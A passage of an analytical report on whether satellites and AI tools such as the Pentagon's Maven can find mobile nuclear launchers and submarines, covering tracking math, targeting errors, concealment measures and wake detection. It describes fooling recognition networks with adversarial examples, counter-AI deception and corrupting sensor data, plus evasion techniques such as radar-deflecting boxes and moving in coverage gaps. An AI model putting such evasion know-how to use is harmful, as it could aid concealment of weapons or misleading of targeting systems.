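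Engineers can partly make up for the shortage. *SAMBA* (2026) describes a network that trains first on ordinary photographs and then on unlabelled radar images, so that it needs fewer labelled ones. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports that adding computer-generated pictures to the training data improved detection. For radar, engineers can simulate the echoes from a digital model of a launcher, but *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) notes that simulated images of military vehicles differ substantially from measured ones. A simulation also can't include features of the launcher that its builders have kept secret.

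An opponent can also try to fool the program directly. Fetter and Sankaran describe adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network mislabel them. A picture that fools one network often fools others, and its maker doesn't need to see the network's code or training data. Researchers in 2020 defeated 13 recently proposed defences, but no known attack succeeds against every defence.

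Laboratory attacks of this kind usually alter the digital picture. A launcher crew can't edit a rival's satellite image, so it would have to produce the same effect with paint or panels that still worked as the light and viewing angle changed. That is much harder, although researchers have fooled the software of self-driving cars with altered stop signs. Fake pictures are a more realistic danger for a state that relies on commercial or published images, because ordinary editing tools can add a launcher to a real scene or remove one. Such a state could compare pictures from several suppliers, but that takes time.

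### Linking detections into a track

A detection gives one position at one moment. To follow a launcher, a program has to decide which dot in the next scan is the same vehicle. The simplest rule is to pick the dot nearest to the launcher's expected position, which fails when another lorry is close by. If similar lorries are spread at random, the chance that none of them comes close enough to cause confusion is:

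chance of no confusion = e^(−traffic density × area of doubt × number of scans)

Suppose there is one lorry similar to the launcher in every 10 square kilometres, a radar scans every ten seconds, and the program can predict the launcher's next position to within 30 metres. The chance of tracking the launcher for an hour without confusing it with a lorry is about 90 per cent. With ten times as many lorries, the chance drops to 36 per cent. With the original number of lorries but predictions good only to within 100 metres, it is 32 per cent.

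Even if 90 per cent of tracks survive each hour, only about 9 per cent would last a whole day. The Stanton Foundation proposal argues that an attacker would need to follow the entire force for days or even weeks before a strike, since some launchers are bound to be hidden when the attacker decides to strike.

Gaps in coverage hinder tracking more than traffic does. In a seven-minute gap, a launcher could reach anywhere in an area of 68 square kilometres, which contains about seven similar lorries at the original traffic density. In a 45-minute gap, the area grows to 2,800 square kilometres and contains about 280 similar lorries.

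A better program, called a Bayesian tracker, keeps several possible explanations and gives each a probability. When new evidence arrives, it multiplies each explanation's probability by how likely that evidence would be if the explanation were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose a launcher disappears near a road junction. When coverage returns, the radar detects one lorry on the north road and another on the east road. The tracker uses the distances to estimate a 50 per cent probability that the launcher is the northern lorry, 30 per cent that it is the eastern one and 20 per cent that it has parked out of sight. A radar image then shows that the northern lorry is unusually long. A launcher would look that long 80 per cent of the time and an ordinary lorry 20 per cent of the time. This evidence changes the three probabilities to 80, 12 and 8 per cent.

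Later the northern lorry stops at a sawmill. The tracker's designers assume a 1 per cent chance that a launcher would do that and a 30 per cent chance that an ordinary lorry would. The probability that the northern lorry is the launcher falls to 12 per cent, against 53 per cent for the eastern lorry and a 35 per cent chance that the launcher is hidden. A simpler program would have settled on the northern lorry after the radar image and stopped watching the others. The Bayesian tracker can change its answer, but the eastern lorry is only slightly more likely than not to be the launcher.

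The number of possible explanations multiplies with each gap in observation. If each gap creates three possibilities, ten gaps create 59,049 combinations for a single launcher. Programs drop the least likely combinations, and a faster computer allows them to keep more.

### Combining sources in Maven

Fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of what is where. It can provide the independent check that a single detector lacks. In the earlier example, with 90 true and 1,000 false alarms, suppose satellites pick up military radio signals near half of the launchers but near only 1 per cent of the other vehicles. Keeping only the alarms with signals nearby leaves 45 launchers and 10 false alarms, so 82 per cent of the remaining alarms are real. But this also discards the 45 launchers whose crews kept radio silence.

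Other sources could fill some of that gap. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* proposed dropping small sensors beside roads to pick up the vibration and engine noise of passing vehicles and compare them with a library of recordings. It added that new technology would not be enough without careful analysis before the battle and faster control of forces during it.

Data fusion is older than the current wave of AI. Grossman and Goldman describe a system that the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 to combine intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids. The system cut the time to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

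The best-documented system today is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used software to analyse drone footage. According to CSIS, the version used by American forces in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since risen. Detections from satellite and drone images appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. The system can also bring in intercepted signals and documents, and it shows the positions of friendly forces.

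Maven also passes detections to strike planners. On one screen, a user can select a detected object, compare the weapons within reach by distance and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Stanley said this work previously involved eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. The founding director of Project Maven recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

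Maven's claimed gains in speed are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the time from intelligence to engagement fell from hours to minutes. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as was previously possible.

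These figures measure output, not accuracy, and they don't show how many of the 1,000 targets were buildings and how many were vehicles. Few accuracy figures are public. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* summarises older tests in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training images. Maven has changed a great deal since then, but the Pentagon has not published comparable results for the current version.

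### Human review

Analysts are supposed to check Maven's detections before anyone acts on them, but false alarms make this slow. Twenty analysts who spend one minute on each of 1,090 alarms need about 55 minutes. A launcher moving at 40 km/h can drive 36 km in that time. The analysts can go faster only by checking less carefully or by relying on the program to discard more of the alarms.

The volume of real detections also encourages trust. The NGA, which runs Maven's image analysis, had stored a billion detections by mid-2025, according to Hvylya's *130 Sites, 1 Billion Detections*. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) put the number of active users at 20,000.

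Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Commanders seem to depend heavily on Maven. Joe O'Callaghan, an NGA official quoted in Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, said that some push back when told they rely on the AI, "but when you ask them what they're looking at on screen, it's the AI". This doesn't prove automation bias, since a commander may have good reason to trust the tool. But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

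A correct detection can still lead to a mistake, because detecting a vehicle does not reveal who is inside. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home, and that two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate, while CSIS maintains that it can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but neither offers figures that would settle the matter.

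In the deadliest known error, an American missile struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing an estimated 120 children. The building had once been part of the military base next door. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

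It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI probably did not create the error but carried it into operations faster and left less opportunity to catch it. If so, having 179 data sources helps little when the relevant one is missing. Keeping data current is also harder for a launcher, whose position can be out of date in minutes, than for a school, which stays in place for years.

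Language models add another source of error because they can produce plausible but false statements. Maven uses them to answer questions in plain English and to look for patterns across thousands of detections. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three American senators asked for an investigation into an aborted military operation whose intelligence may have included false information generated by AI. The report has not been independently confirmed.

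### What more computing can and cannot fix

Some limits on finding a launcher come from how the data is processed, and others come from what the sensors recorded. If a perfect analyst with unlimited time and all the recorded data could find the launcher, more computing or better software could in principle find it too. Examples include a launcher in a picture that nobody has opened, one whose track a simple program dropped at a junction, and one that could be found by connecting a clue in a separate database. Delays in processing and downloading data are also limits of the first kind, and they are already shrinking.

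Poor accuracy in new landscapes is partly a software problem. A trained person can often recognise a familiar lorry against unfamiliar ground, so a better network should be able to do the same. Training it on generated and simulated pictures may help. But if nobody outside the owner's army has seen a particular launcher under its winter cover, analysts can't know exactly what to look for or exactly what to train the network to detect.

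Other limits come from missing data, which better analysis cannot replace. No program can find a vehicle that cloud hid from a camera, or recover which turning a launcher took while no satellite was overhead. If a decoy matches a launcher in everything the sensors measure, no program can tell them apart from that data. After the 45-minute gap in the earlier example, a faster computer could list the 280 similar lorries sooner, but it could pick out the launcher only if some sensor had recorded a difference.

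## How mobile launchers defeat surveillance

A launcher's owner can put it under cover, make it hard to tell apart from ordinary lorries, move it when nobody can follow it, or interfere with the satellites. Disrupting any one step the attacker relies on is enough to protect the launcher.

### Staying out of sight

None of the five kinds of satellite sensor can detect a silent vehicle inside a tunnel. But tunnels are expensive to dig, and their entrances stay in one place for decades, so analysts can look for the entrances in old pictures. An attacker who knows where the entrances are may not need to destroy the launcher, because blocking every exit also stops it from firing. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis of China's nuclear forces, notes that the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites and block access to them with conventional weapons.

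Simple shelters protect launchers through their number rather than their strength. Suppose a state shuffles 20 launchers among 200 identical sheds. An attacker who can't tell which sheds are full has to hit all 200. But if the full sheds have more guards, tyre tracks or radio traffic than the empty ones, the attacker can tell them apart, so the state has to pay for the same activity at every shed.

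Roadside buildings and trees can hide a mobile launcher from radar satellites. Li calculated the effect for a launcher 3.1 metres high, driving 3 metres from a row of 10-metre buildings. The buildings hide it from any satellite on their side of the road that is less than 51 degrees above the horizon. Moving-target radar can't work when the satellite is higher than 70 degrees, so a satellite on that side can detect the launcher only between 51 and 70 degrees. Li put the chance of detection at less than one in four, and at almost zero on a road with trees on both sides. Buildings on one side of a road protect less well as satellites become more numerous, because a satellite on the open side has a clear view of the launcher.

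Nets can cover a parked launcher, and Li reports that Chinese crews have used nets that distort its heat signal. But software can flag a net that appears in a clearing that was empty the day before.

Moving-target radar can't detect a parked launcher, but the crew still needs food, fuel and guards, and each extra day in the same woods gives imaging satellites another chance to find the launcher. The crew also has to uncover the missile to fire it. In a Chinese exercise that Li cites, preparing a launch took about half an hour.

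### Decoys and disguise

Decoys make an attacker use weapons on false targets. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 300 good decoys, all moving at 40 km/h, and satellites locate all 400. At eight warheads per target, Li's figure for that speed, the attacker needs 800 warheads for the launchers alone and 3,200 for all 400 objects, slightly more than all the American missile warheads Li counted. Better sensors would only partly solve this. If they classify launchers and decoys correctly nine times in ten, the attacker can cut the list to 120 objects, but the list will leave out ten real launchers.

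An inflatable dummy is cheap and may fool a camera, but it has no warm engine, doesn't drive, and reflects radar differently from a steel vehicle. To fool every sensor, a decoy needs an engine, a metal body of the right shape, an escort and some radio traffic, and it then costs nearly as much as a launcher without its missile. Li thinks China may have sent out launchers with dummy missiles for training. Those would make excellent decoys because they look the same from the outside as launchers with real missiles.

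A country can also disguise a launcher as a common lorry, so that a million civilian vehicles serve as decoys. The missile has to be small enough to fit inside, and escort vehicles may give the launcher away. The disguise also endangers civilian drivers, since an attacker who can't tell launchers from lorries may fire at both.

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops practise "counter-AI warfare", which includes changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's program misidentifies them. The training shows how seriously Chinese planners take the threat, but not whether the tricks would work. Recognition networks do poorly in unfamiliar scenes, which favours the side that is hiding, but Chinese troops can practise only against programs they own or can guess at.

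### Breaking the track

Even if an attacker has found a launcher, its crew can make it safe again by moving it between satellite passes. To do this, the crew must know where the satellites are, and satellite owners have tried to hide them. Satellite Observation's *Contested Space II* (2018) describes MISTY, a secret American programme of satellites intended to avoid Soviet detection and photograph whatever the Soviets hid when they knew a satellite was coming. The United States cancelled it after two satellites because of the cost. Very small satellites are also harder to detect. The French space-surveillance radar Graves can't detect objects less than half a metre across, but a radar satellite powerful enough to search for launchers is unlikely to be that small.

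In 2007 Li considered precise evasion of this kind unreliable, because a satellite can change its speed slightly and depart from its predicted path. Li expected China to get better at tracking objects in space, but China's bigger problem now is the number of satellites. A launcher moving at 20 km/h covers only 1.7 km in a five-minute gap between satellite passes, so its crew needs hiding places no farther apart than that along the route.

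A launcher can also escape tracking while a satellite is overhead. Moving-target radar loses any vehicle moving at right angles to its line of sight, and Li calculated that a launcher driving straight at 20 km/h would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time. Almost any bend in a road can cause such a gap. On an empty road the radar soon detects the vehicle again, but at a busy junction it detects several lorries and may not be able to distinguish the launcher from the others. Using traffic this way means moving a nuclear missile among civilians, which exposes it to accidents, theft and witnesses with phones.

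### Interfering with the satellites

A jammer transmits noise on a radar's frequency to drown out the echo. The jammer has an advantage because its signal travels one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while the radar's echo weakens with the fourth power. But the attacker can infer from the jamming that there may be something to hide, and satellites with radio receivers can locate its source. The launchers' owner can also jam empty areas, but this takes more jammers.

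A laser can dazzle a satellite's camera by swamping it with light. The laser has to follow each satellite across the sky, protects only the area around itself, and has no effect on radar.

Destroying satellites is the most drastic option. Gallagher and Sankaran write in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* that China confirmed its ability to threaten satellites in low orbit in 2007, when it destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a ground-based missile. China and Russia have since developed a wider range of capabilities. A fleet of hundreds of satellites is much less vulnerable to such missiles than a few large ones. By the Congressional Budget Office's formula, destroying 100 of 200 capable radar satellites would reduce the share of time that a given place is in view only from 96 to 79 per cent. The debris would endanger everyone's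 satellites, including the hider's own. A nuclear power that suddenly lost its satellites might also conclude that it was under attack.

### Why cheap measures could undo costly radars

Li and MacDonald both concluded that a state could cheaply defeat an expensive system of radar satellites. Li's clearest example is a box over the launcher, whose flat top and nearly vertical sides reflect most of the radar pulse away from the satellite. A lorry is easier to shield than an aircraft because it doesn't have to fly, and because moving-target radar can't detect it when the satellite is directly overhead, which is when the flat top would reflect most strongly. The front is the hardest part to shield because the driver has to see out.

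Li calculated that the United States would need 29 more satellites if the box cut the launcher's radar echo to a fifth. Those satellites would cost about $2.9 billion at the price an earlier Pentagon radar programme had hoped to pay, about $100 million each. Fitting boxes to Li's 20 launchers would cost $20 million, even at $1 million per box. The United States could instead make its radars five times as powerful, or have several satellites watch each place from different directions. Li judged both options expensive and technically difficult, and concluded that the competition between hiding and tracking did not favour the United States.

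MacDonald thought present or future radar satellites were unlikely to meaningfully upset the nuclear balance by exposing mobile missiles, because several countermeasures were "low cost or already at hand".

The agreement between the two studies is fairly strong evidence because their methods differed. MacDonald simulated whole constellations and attacks, while Li worked mainly from geometry and the physics of radar. But Li's smallest echoes are theoretical, and the wheels, joints and mud on a real box could make its echo larger. Even a box that returned no echo would leave a dark shadow in a radar image. Both studies also concern only radar in space, so neither shows that the same measures would defeat radar, cameras, radio receivers and spies working together.

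### When the hider is American

The United States now also has reason to worry about hiding launchers. The Army's new multidomain task forces and the Marine Corps' new littoral regiments would use land-based non-nuclear missiles to keep enemy ships out of parts of the Pacific. In the *Naval War College Review* article *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) says the survival of their launchers against the Chinese military is in question and argues that countering surveillance may prove crucial.

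Conventional mobile launchers are harder to hide than nuclear ones because they have to fire during the fighting, perhaps repeatedly, and each launch reveals their position. Some would also operate on islands. If an island covers 200 square kilometres, the attacker never has to search more than that, however long the gap between satellite passes.

A mainland Chinese strategist argues that Taiwan offers its American-made rocket launchers little room to manoeuvre or hide (Seibo, 2026, *China expert mocks Taiwan's HIMARS as 'porcupine in a glass box'*). The strategist has an interest in discouraging Taiwan from buying the weapons. Taiwan covers about 36,000 square kilometres, so the argument applies better to much smaller islands.

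### AI as a tool for hiding

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expect AI to help the hider more than most accounts suggest. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* divides warfare into four contests (quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence) and considers how AI might change each one. They reason mostly from principles and history, and their analysis of hiding and finding doesn't include a trial of real sensors against real decoys.

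The first reason to expect deception to become more effective is that software could plan it. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, time movements to gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic and sometimes deliberately reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Successful deception used to depend on a few talented people, but a program could run it continuously, and self-driving decoys wouldn't need crews.

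The second reason is that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed can rise steeply as the problem grows. In radar tracking, for example, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match 20 dots in one scan with 20 dots in the next, yet a standard program finds the best match almost at once. But matching three or more scans together is NP-hard.

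The NP-hardness argument is weaker than it sounds, because tracking programs routinely accept answers that are good enough. Lin (2025) raises the same objection in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a generally admiring review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, which a commander may never face. An approximate answer can also take far less computing if the program's designers have made the right assumptions about the problem, though a skilled hider would try to make those assumptions wrong.

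The third reason, false or missing data, is the most convincing. Even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. If some of the data may be false, an analyst needs a theory about which data to ignore, and as Lin explains it, Geist argues that this theory has to come from outside the data. Extra sensors don't solve the problem if their data may be false too. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes generative AI as a way to produce false radar, heat and radio signatures to mislead other machines. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argues that relying on AI to analyse large amounts of data makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy.

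Lin adds that a state knows its own launchers well and can run mock attacks on them to see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to guess. This advantage is limited because the state doesn't know exactly what the attacker's sensors can detect, so it may not find out that a decoy has failed until the missiles arrive.

Geist is one of the RAND report's seven authors, and he had already proposed fog of war machines with a colleague in War on the Rocks in 2019. The article, the book and the report are therefore one line of argument, not three independent confirmations. The RAND group calls its assessment preliminary and says that researchers are only beginning to understand how AI will change fighting. According to ScienceBlog, the group also expects the advantage to go to whichever side reorganises best, which could be the side doing the searching.

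### The case for the finders

Other strategists think mobile missiles are becoming easier to find. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, and Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, who both expect many sensors combined with AI to achieve what no single sensor can.

The case that surveillance can find mobile launchers is strongest when a launcher has to evade several kinds of sensor at once. A net that hides it from a camera may not hide it from radar, and a decoy with the right shape may have the wrong temperature. If four sensors each have a 90 per cent chance of missing a hidden launcher, and their failures are independent, all four will miss it only 66 per cent of the time, so about 34 of every 100 launchers would be exposed. The calculation doesn't apply to launchers in tunnels, because a tunnel blocks all the sensors together. Solid cover is therefore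 likely to stay useful longer than paint, nets or cheap decoys.

Hiding also makes a missile force harder to command. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, which summarises a 2016 article by Bracken, points out that a silo missile needs only the order to fire, while a mobile one also needs orders about where and when to move, new aiming data for each position, spare parts, technicians and guards with their own vehicles. Many states add a separate warhead crew for safety. All these people have to communicate, and cables laid in advance could reveal the hiding places.

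A crew that avoids this exposure by staying silent and away from its warhead is less ready to fire. In another Chinese exercise that Li describes, crews fitted the warheads on the fifth day of a patrol and simulated a launch on the eighth. Such a delay is acceptable for a state that only needs to retaliate eventually, but much more dangerous for one that expects to lose its commanders or communications in the first hours.

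Years of archived images can also show which roads launchers use in exercises, where they stop and which workshops repair them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute compares the search to the way Uber sends cars to districts where it expects customers. An attacker could likewise concentrate satellites, drones and agents on the districts where launchers are most likely to be, and also use hacked cameras, number-plate readers and the crews' phones. Narrowing the search this way would greatly reduce false alarms.

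The comparison with Uber is flawed because Uber's drivers and customers report their own positions, while missile crews try to hide theirs. Peacetime habits may also mislead analysts, since a state can train in one region and save another for war, or stage false routines for satellites to record. But crews that never practise at their wartime sites will be worse at using them.

Earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and the first American satellites dedicated to tracking ground vehicles are not yet in orbit.

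### Warning time and money

Most ways of hiding a mobile launcher work only after it has left its garage. CSIS used detection probabilities from a 2020 study by Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, to estimate the effect of an American strike on China's mobile missiles. Very few launchers would survive a strike in peacetime. Considerably more would survive on high alert, but a strike in the 2030s could still leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. These numbers depend on assumptions about how often American sensors would detect a launcher, and on China sending its launchers to underground sites. The gap between peacetime and alert is more reliable than either figure because it comes mainly from launchers leaving places that the attacker already knows.

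| Measure | Need for warning | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels and shelters | Low if launchers live in them, high if they have to drive there | All, but in very different numbers |
| Trees, nets and staying still | High, because launchers have to disperse first | All |
| Decoys | Low if launchers and decoys are always mixed, otherwise high | Simple dummies: all; full false convoys: mainly China and Russia |
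| Moving in gaps or traffic | High | All, but tracking satellites that change course takes costly equipment |
| Radar shields | None once fitted | Probably all |
| Jamming and dazzling | Some, to put equipment in place | Mainly China and Russia |
| Destroying satellites | High, and hard to justify before a war | China, Russia and India |

Li proposed that China relocate a few missiles at a time in peacetime, choosing cloudy weather and sheltered roads, and hide them without their warheads, so that it would depend less on warning. Small vehicles would bring the warheads when needed. Moving missiles this way is also less likely to alarm a rival than dispersing the whole force in a crisis. The plan would fail if Chinese leaders came to believe that American radars could follow every move. Li warned that they might then keep warheads on mobile missiles, which would increase the risk of accidents.

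Russia and China can combine most of these measures and have vast territories to use them in. Pakistan and North Korea can dig tunnels, hang nets and build simple decoys, but they have much less land to hide in. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, a fifth of the area that the Congressional Budget Office estimated nine radar satellites could image in a day at 1-metre resolution. Neither Pakistan nor North Korea has its own satellites to detect a missile launch, so a launcher that isn't already hidden when an attack begins may not have time to leave its base.

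## What a submerged submarine reveals to a satellite

The sea hides a submarine, so its crew doesn't have to arrange cover as a missile launcher's crew does. Missile submarines are close to 170 metres long and about 13 metres across, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). A radar satellite could easily find a steel object of that size in an open field, but a few metres of seawater hide it completely from radar. Satellites therefore have to look for indirect traces, such as a change in the waves, or rely on the few signals that cross water, such as blue-green light and magnetic fields.

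### Why radar stops at the surface

Salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. In ordinary seawater, the wave's strength drops to about a third at a depth of roughly:

fading depth in metres ≈ 250 ÷ √(frequency in hertz)

A radar with 3-centimetre waves works at 10 billion hertz, a frequency so high that its pulse fades within 2 or 3 millimetres of entering seawater. *Advanced Synthetic Aperture Radar-based Surface and Underwater Object Detection and Classification*, Hansen's research project at the University of Adelaide, therefore rules out detecting a submerged submarine directly by radar and looks for changes in surface currents and swell instead.

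Lower-frequency radio waves reach deeper into seawater. Navies send orders to submarines at around 20,000 hertz, where the fading depth is 1.8 metres, and a powerful transmitter can reach an antenna several times deeper than that. But waves at this frequency are 15 km long, so no antenna that fits on a satellite could use them to pick out a submarine.

### The hump and the V-shaped wake

A moving submarine pushes water aside, which raises a low hump on the surface above the hull. Wren and May (1997), two Australian air force officers who surveyed ways of detecting submarines from above, give the hump's height as 6 centimetres for a submarine moving at 20 knots (37 km/h) at a depth of 50 metres, and 1 millimetre for one moving at 5 knots at 100 metres. These figures fit a height that grows with the square of speed and shrinks with the square of depth.

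A missile submarine on patrol moves at only a few knots, so the hump it raises on the sea surface is roughly a millimetre high. Ordinary ocean waves are often a metre or more high, and the hump has no sharp edge to distinguish it from them.

Ships and submarines also leave a V-shaped pattern of waves, called a Kelvin wake, with an angle of about 39 degrees between its arms. The waves directly behind the vessel have to keep pace with it, and this fixes their length:

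wavelength = 2π × speed² ÷ gravitational acceleration

The waves in a submarine's Kelvin wake are 68 metres long at 20 knots but only about 4 metres long at 5 knots. The water's motion in a surface wave nearly vanishes at a depth of half a wavelength, so a hull far below that depth can hardly raise the wave at all. By Wren and May's figures, a submarine 50 metres deep and moving at 20 knots can still make a wake about 2 centimetres high. At 100 metres and 5 knots, they call the wake immeasurably small.

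The propeller and hull also leave a trail of churned water. This turbulence smooths out small waves for many kilometres behind a surface ship, but a deep submarine's wake usually flattens before it reaches the surface because the layers of increasingly light water above it resist mixing.

### Internal waves

A submarine can also disturb the thermocline, the layer between the warm upper ocean and the cold water below, where temperature falls and density rises sharply with depth. The disturbance sets off internal waves, which travel along the thermocline much as ordinary waves travel along the surface. Wren and May considered internal waves the most promising surface trace, because a crew can't get rid of them simply by slowing down and diving.

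Internal waves barely change the height of the sea. They produce weak currents at the surface, which bunch ripples together in some places and spread them out in others. Radar can detect this because it responds mainly to ripples of one length, at which the echoes from successive crests return in step:

ripple length = radar wavelength ÷ (2 × sine of the beam's angle from vertical)

The American ocean satellite Seasat used radar waves 23.5 centimetres long at an angle of about 23 degrees, so it responded mainly to ripples 30 centimetres long. *Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging of Internal Waves*, by Gasparovic, Apel and colleagues, describes a 1984 experiment off Long Island that provided measurements for testing this theory. The internal waves in that experiment were natural.

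The method does not work on a calm day, because there are no ripples for the currents to rearrange, and strong wind or rain can erase the pattern. Any trace also lies behind the submarine, which keeps moving while the disturbance travels upwards. Wren and May give typical periods of 10 to 100 minutes for internal waves. A submarine at 5 knots covers 1.5 km in 10 minutes and 15 km in 100, so a radar image of the trace would still leave a large area to search.

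Natural internal waves, which can form when tides flow over an uneven seabed, are a bigger obstacle because they are so common. *The imaging of internal waves by the SEASAT-A synthetic aperture radar* (1984) maps the markings these waves leave in Seasat images covering 5 million square kilometres of the north-east Atlantic. The markings appear in two thirds of the images, from Iceland to the Azores.

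### What Seasat recorded in 1978

Most public claims that satellites can find submarines go back to Seasat. NASA launched it in June 1978 to study the oceans, and a short circuit ended the mission that October. In about 100 days, its radar imaged an area equal to a fifth of the Earth's surface. The *Seasat SAR Oceans and Ice Image Atlas* reproduces 51 of the images, which show waves, currents, eddies, sea ice and ships.

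The radar images surprised oceanographers in two ways. In some shallow seas, they showed the shape of the seabed, because currents speed up or slow down as they pass over it and change the ripples on the surface. They also showed ship wakes with much narrower angles than Kelvin wake theory predicted. According to *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research*, a study by the American defence contractor SAIC, these surprises started an argument about submarines because, if scientists could not explain what the radar had already recorded, they could hardly be sure that it would miss a submarine.

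The JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the American government, examined the narrow wakes. Its *SEASAT Report* (Case, Dashen and colleagues, 1985) describes them as the wakes of surface ships. Their angles ranged from about 3 degrees to, in rare cases, the full 39 degrees, and some were 10 to 15 km long. Nobody had matched an image to a particular ship, so the panel did not know the ships' sizes or speeds.

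Internal waves were an obvious explanation for such narrow wakes, but the panel calculated that a ship's internal waves were too weak. The radar echo from a rough sea varies randomly from one pixel to the next by about as much as its average strength. To detect a small change in the average, the radar has to combine many pixels:

pixels needed ≈ 1 ÷ (fractional change in the echo)²

Natural internal waves change the radar echo by 10 to 30 per cent, so 100 pixels or fewer are enough to detect them. A surface ship's internal waves change it by only about 0.01 per cent, so detecting them takes 100 million pixels. A wake in a Seasat image has at most 10,000 pixels, which is too few.

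A modern radar with ten times finer resolution in both directions captures 100 times as many pixels of the same wake. Averaging them could in principle reveal a change in the echo of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. But averaging removes only random variation, not the effect of natural internal waves, which change the echo at least a thousand times as much as the ship's waves do.

The panel's figure applies to surface ships. A submarine travelling inside the thermocline disturbs it more directly than a surface ship does, so it could make stronger internal waves, though a slow patrol speed weakens them. Case and colleagues also found an exception in the Strait of Georgia, off western Canada, where the water layers differ so sharply that internal waves behind ships are visible to the naked eye. A submarine crossing such water would be at greater risk of detection than one in the open ocean.

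The panel ruled out internal waves in most cases, so it concluded that the narrow wakes must be some part of the Kelvin wake. It could not work out which part, and called this result "somewhat unsatisfying".

The press made more dramatic claims in 1999, after an American scientist admitted passing secrets about ocean radar to China. Deseret News' *U.S. loses hold on sub-spotting technique* reported that Seasat had recorded submarine wakes, that the Pentagon had blocked the release of images showing deep wakes, and that experts believed radar could expose submarines hundreds of feet down but not thousands. That range would include most missile submarines on patrol. But the article also described the method as hard to put into practice after years of study. According to *Reports Show Scientist Gave U.S. Radar Secrets to China*, the former manager of the American-British research programme said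 it was still in development and that officials disagreed about its value.

A V-shaped wake with no ship at its tip could still have come from a surface ship, because radar images misplace moving objects. A ship heading towards Seasat's track at 10 metres per second would have appeared about 450 metres from its own wake. To confirm that a submarine made a wake, analysts would need to match it to the navy's record of where the submarine was at that moment. Nobody has published such a match for Seasat, or publicly shown that later ocean radars with finer resolution can identify a submarine's wake.

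The Soviet Union studied the same problem. SAIC judged that Soviet scientists had tested radar at sea for several years longer than the Americans and had excellent wave theory, but lagged in digital processing. After reports that Russian scientists could detect submerged submarines this way, the United States and Russia ran a joint experiment in July 1992. Wren and May report that the experiment clearly detected internal waves, but it included no submarines.

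### Finding wakes by computer

Computers have become much better at finding faint wakes. Many programs use the Radon transform, which adds up an image's brightness along every straight line. A wake too faint to notice in any one pixel can become a distinct point in the result. Along a line of 400 pixels, the wake's signal grows 400-fold while random noise grows only 20-fold, so the ratio of signal to noise improves 20-fold.

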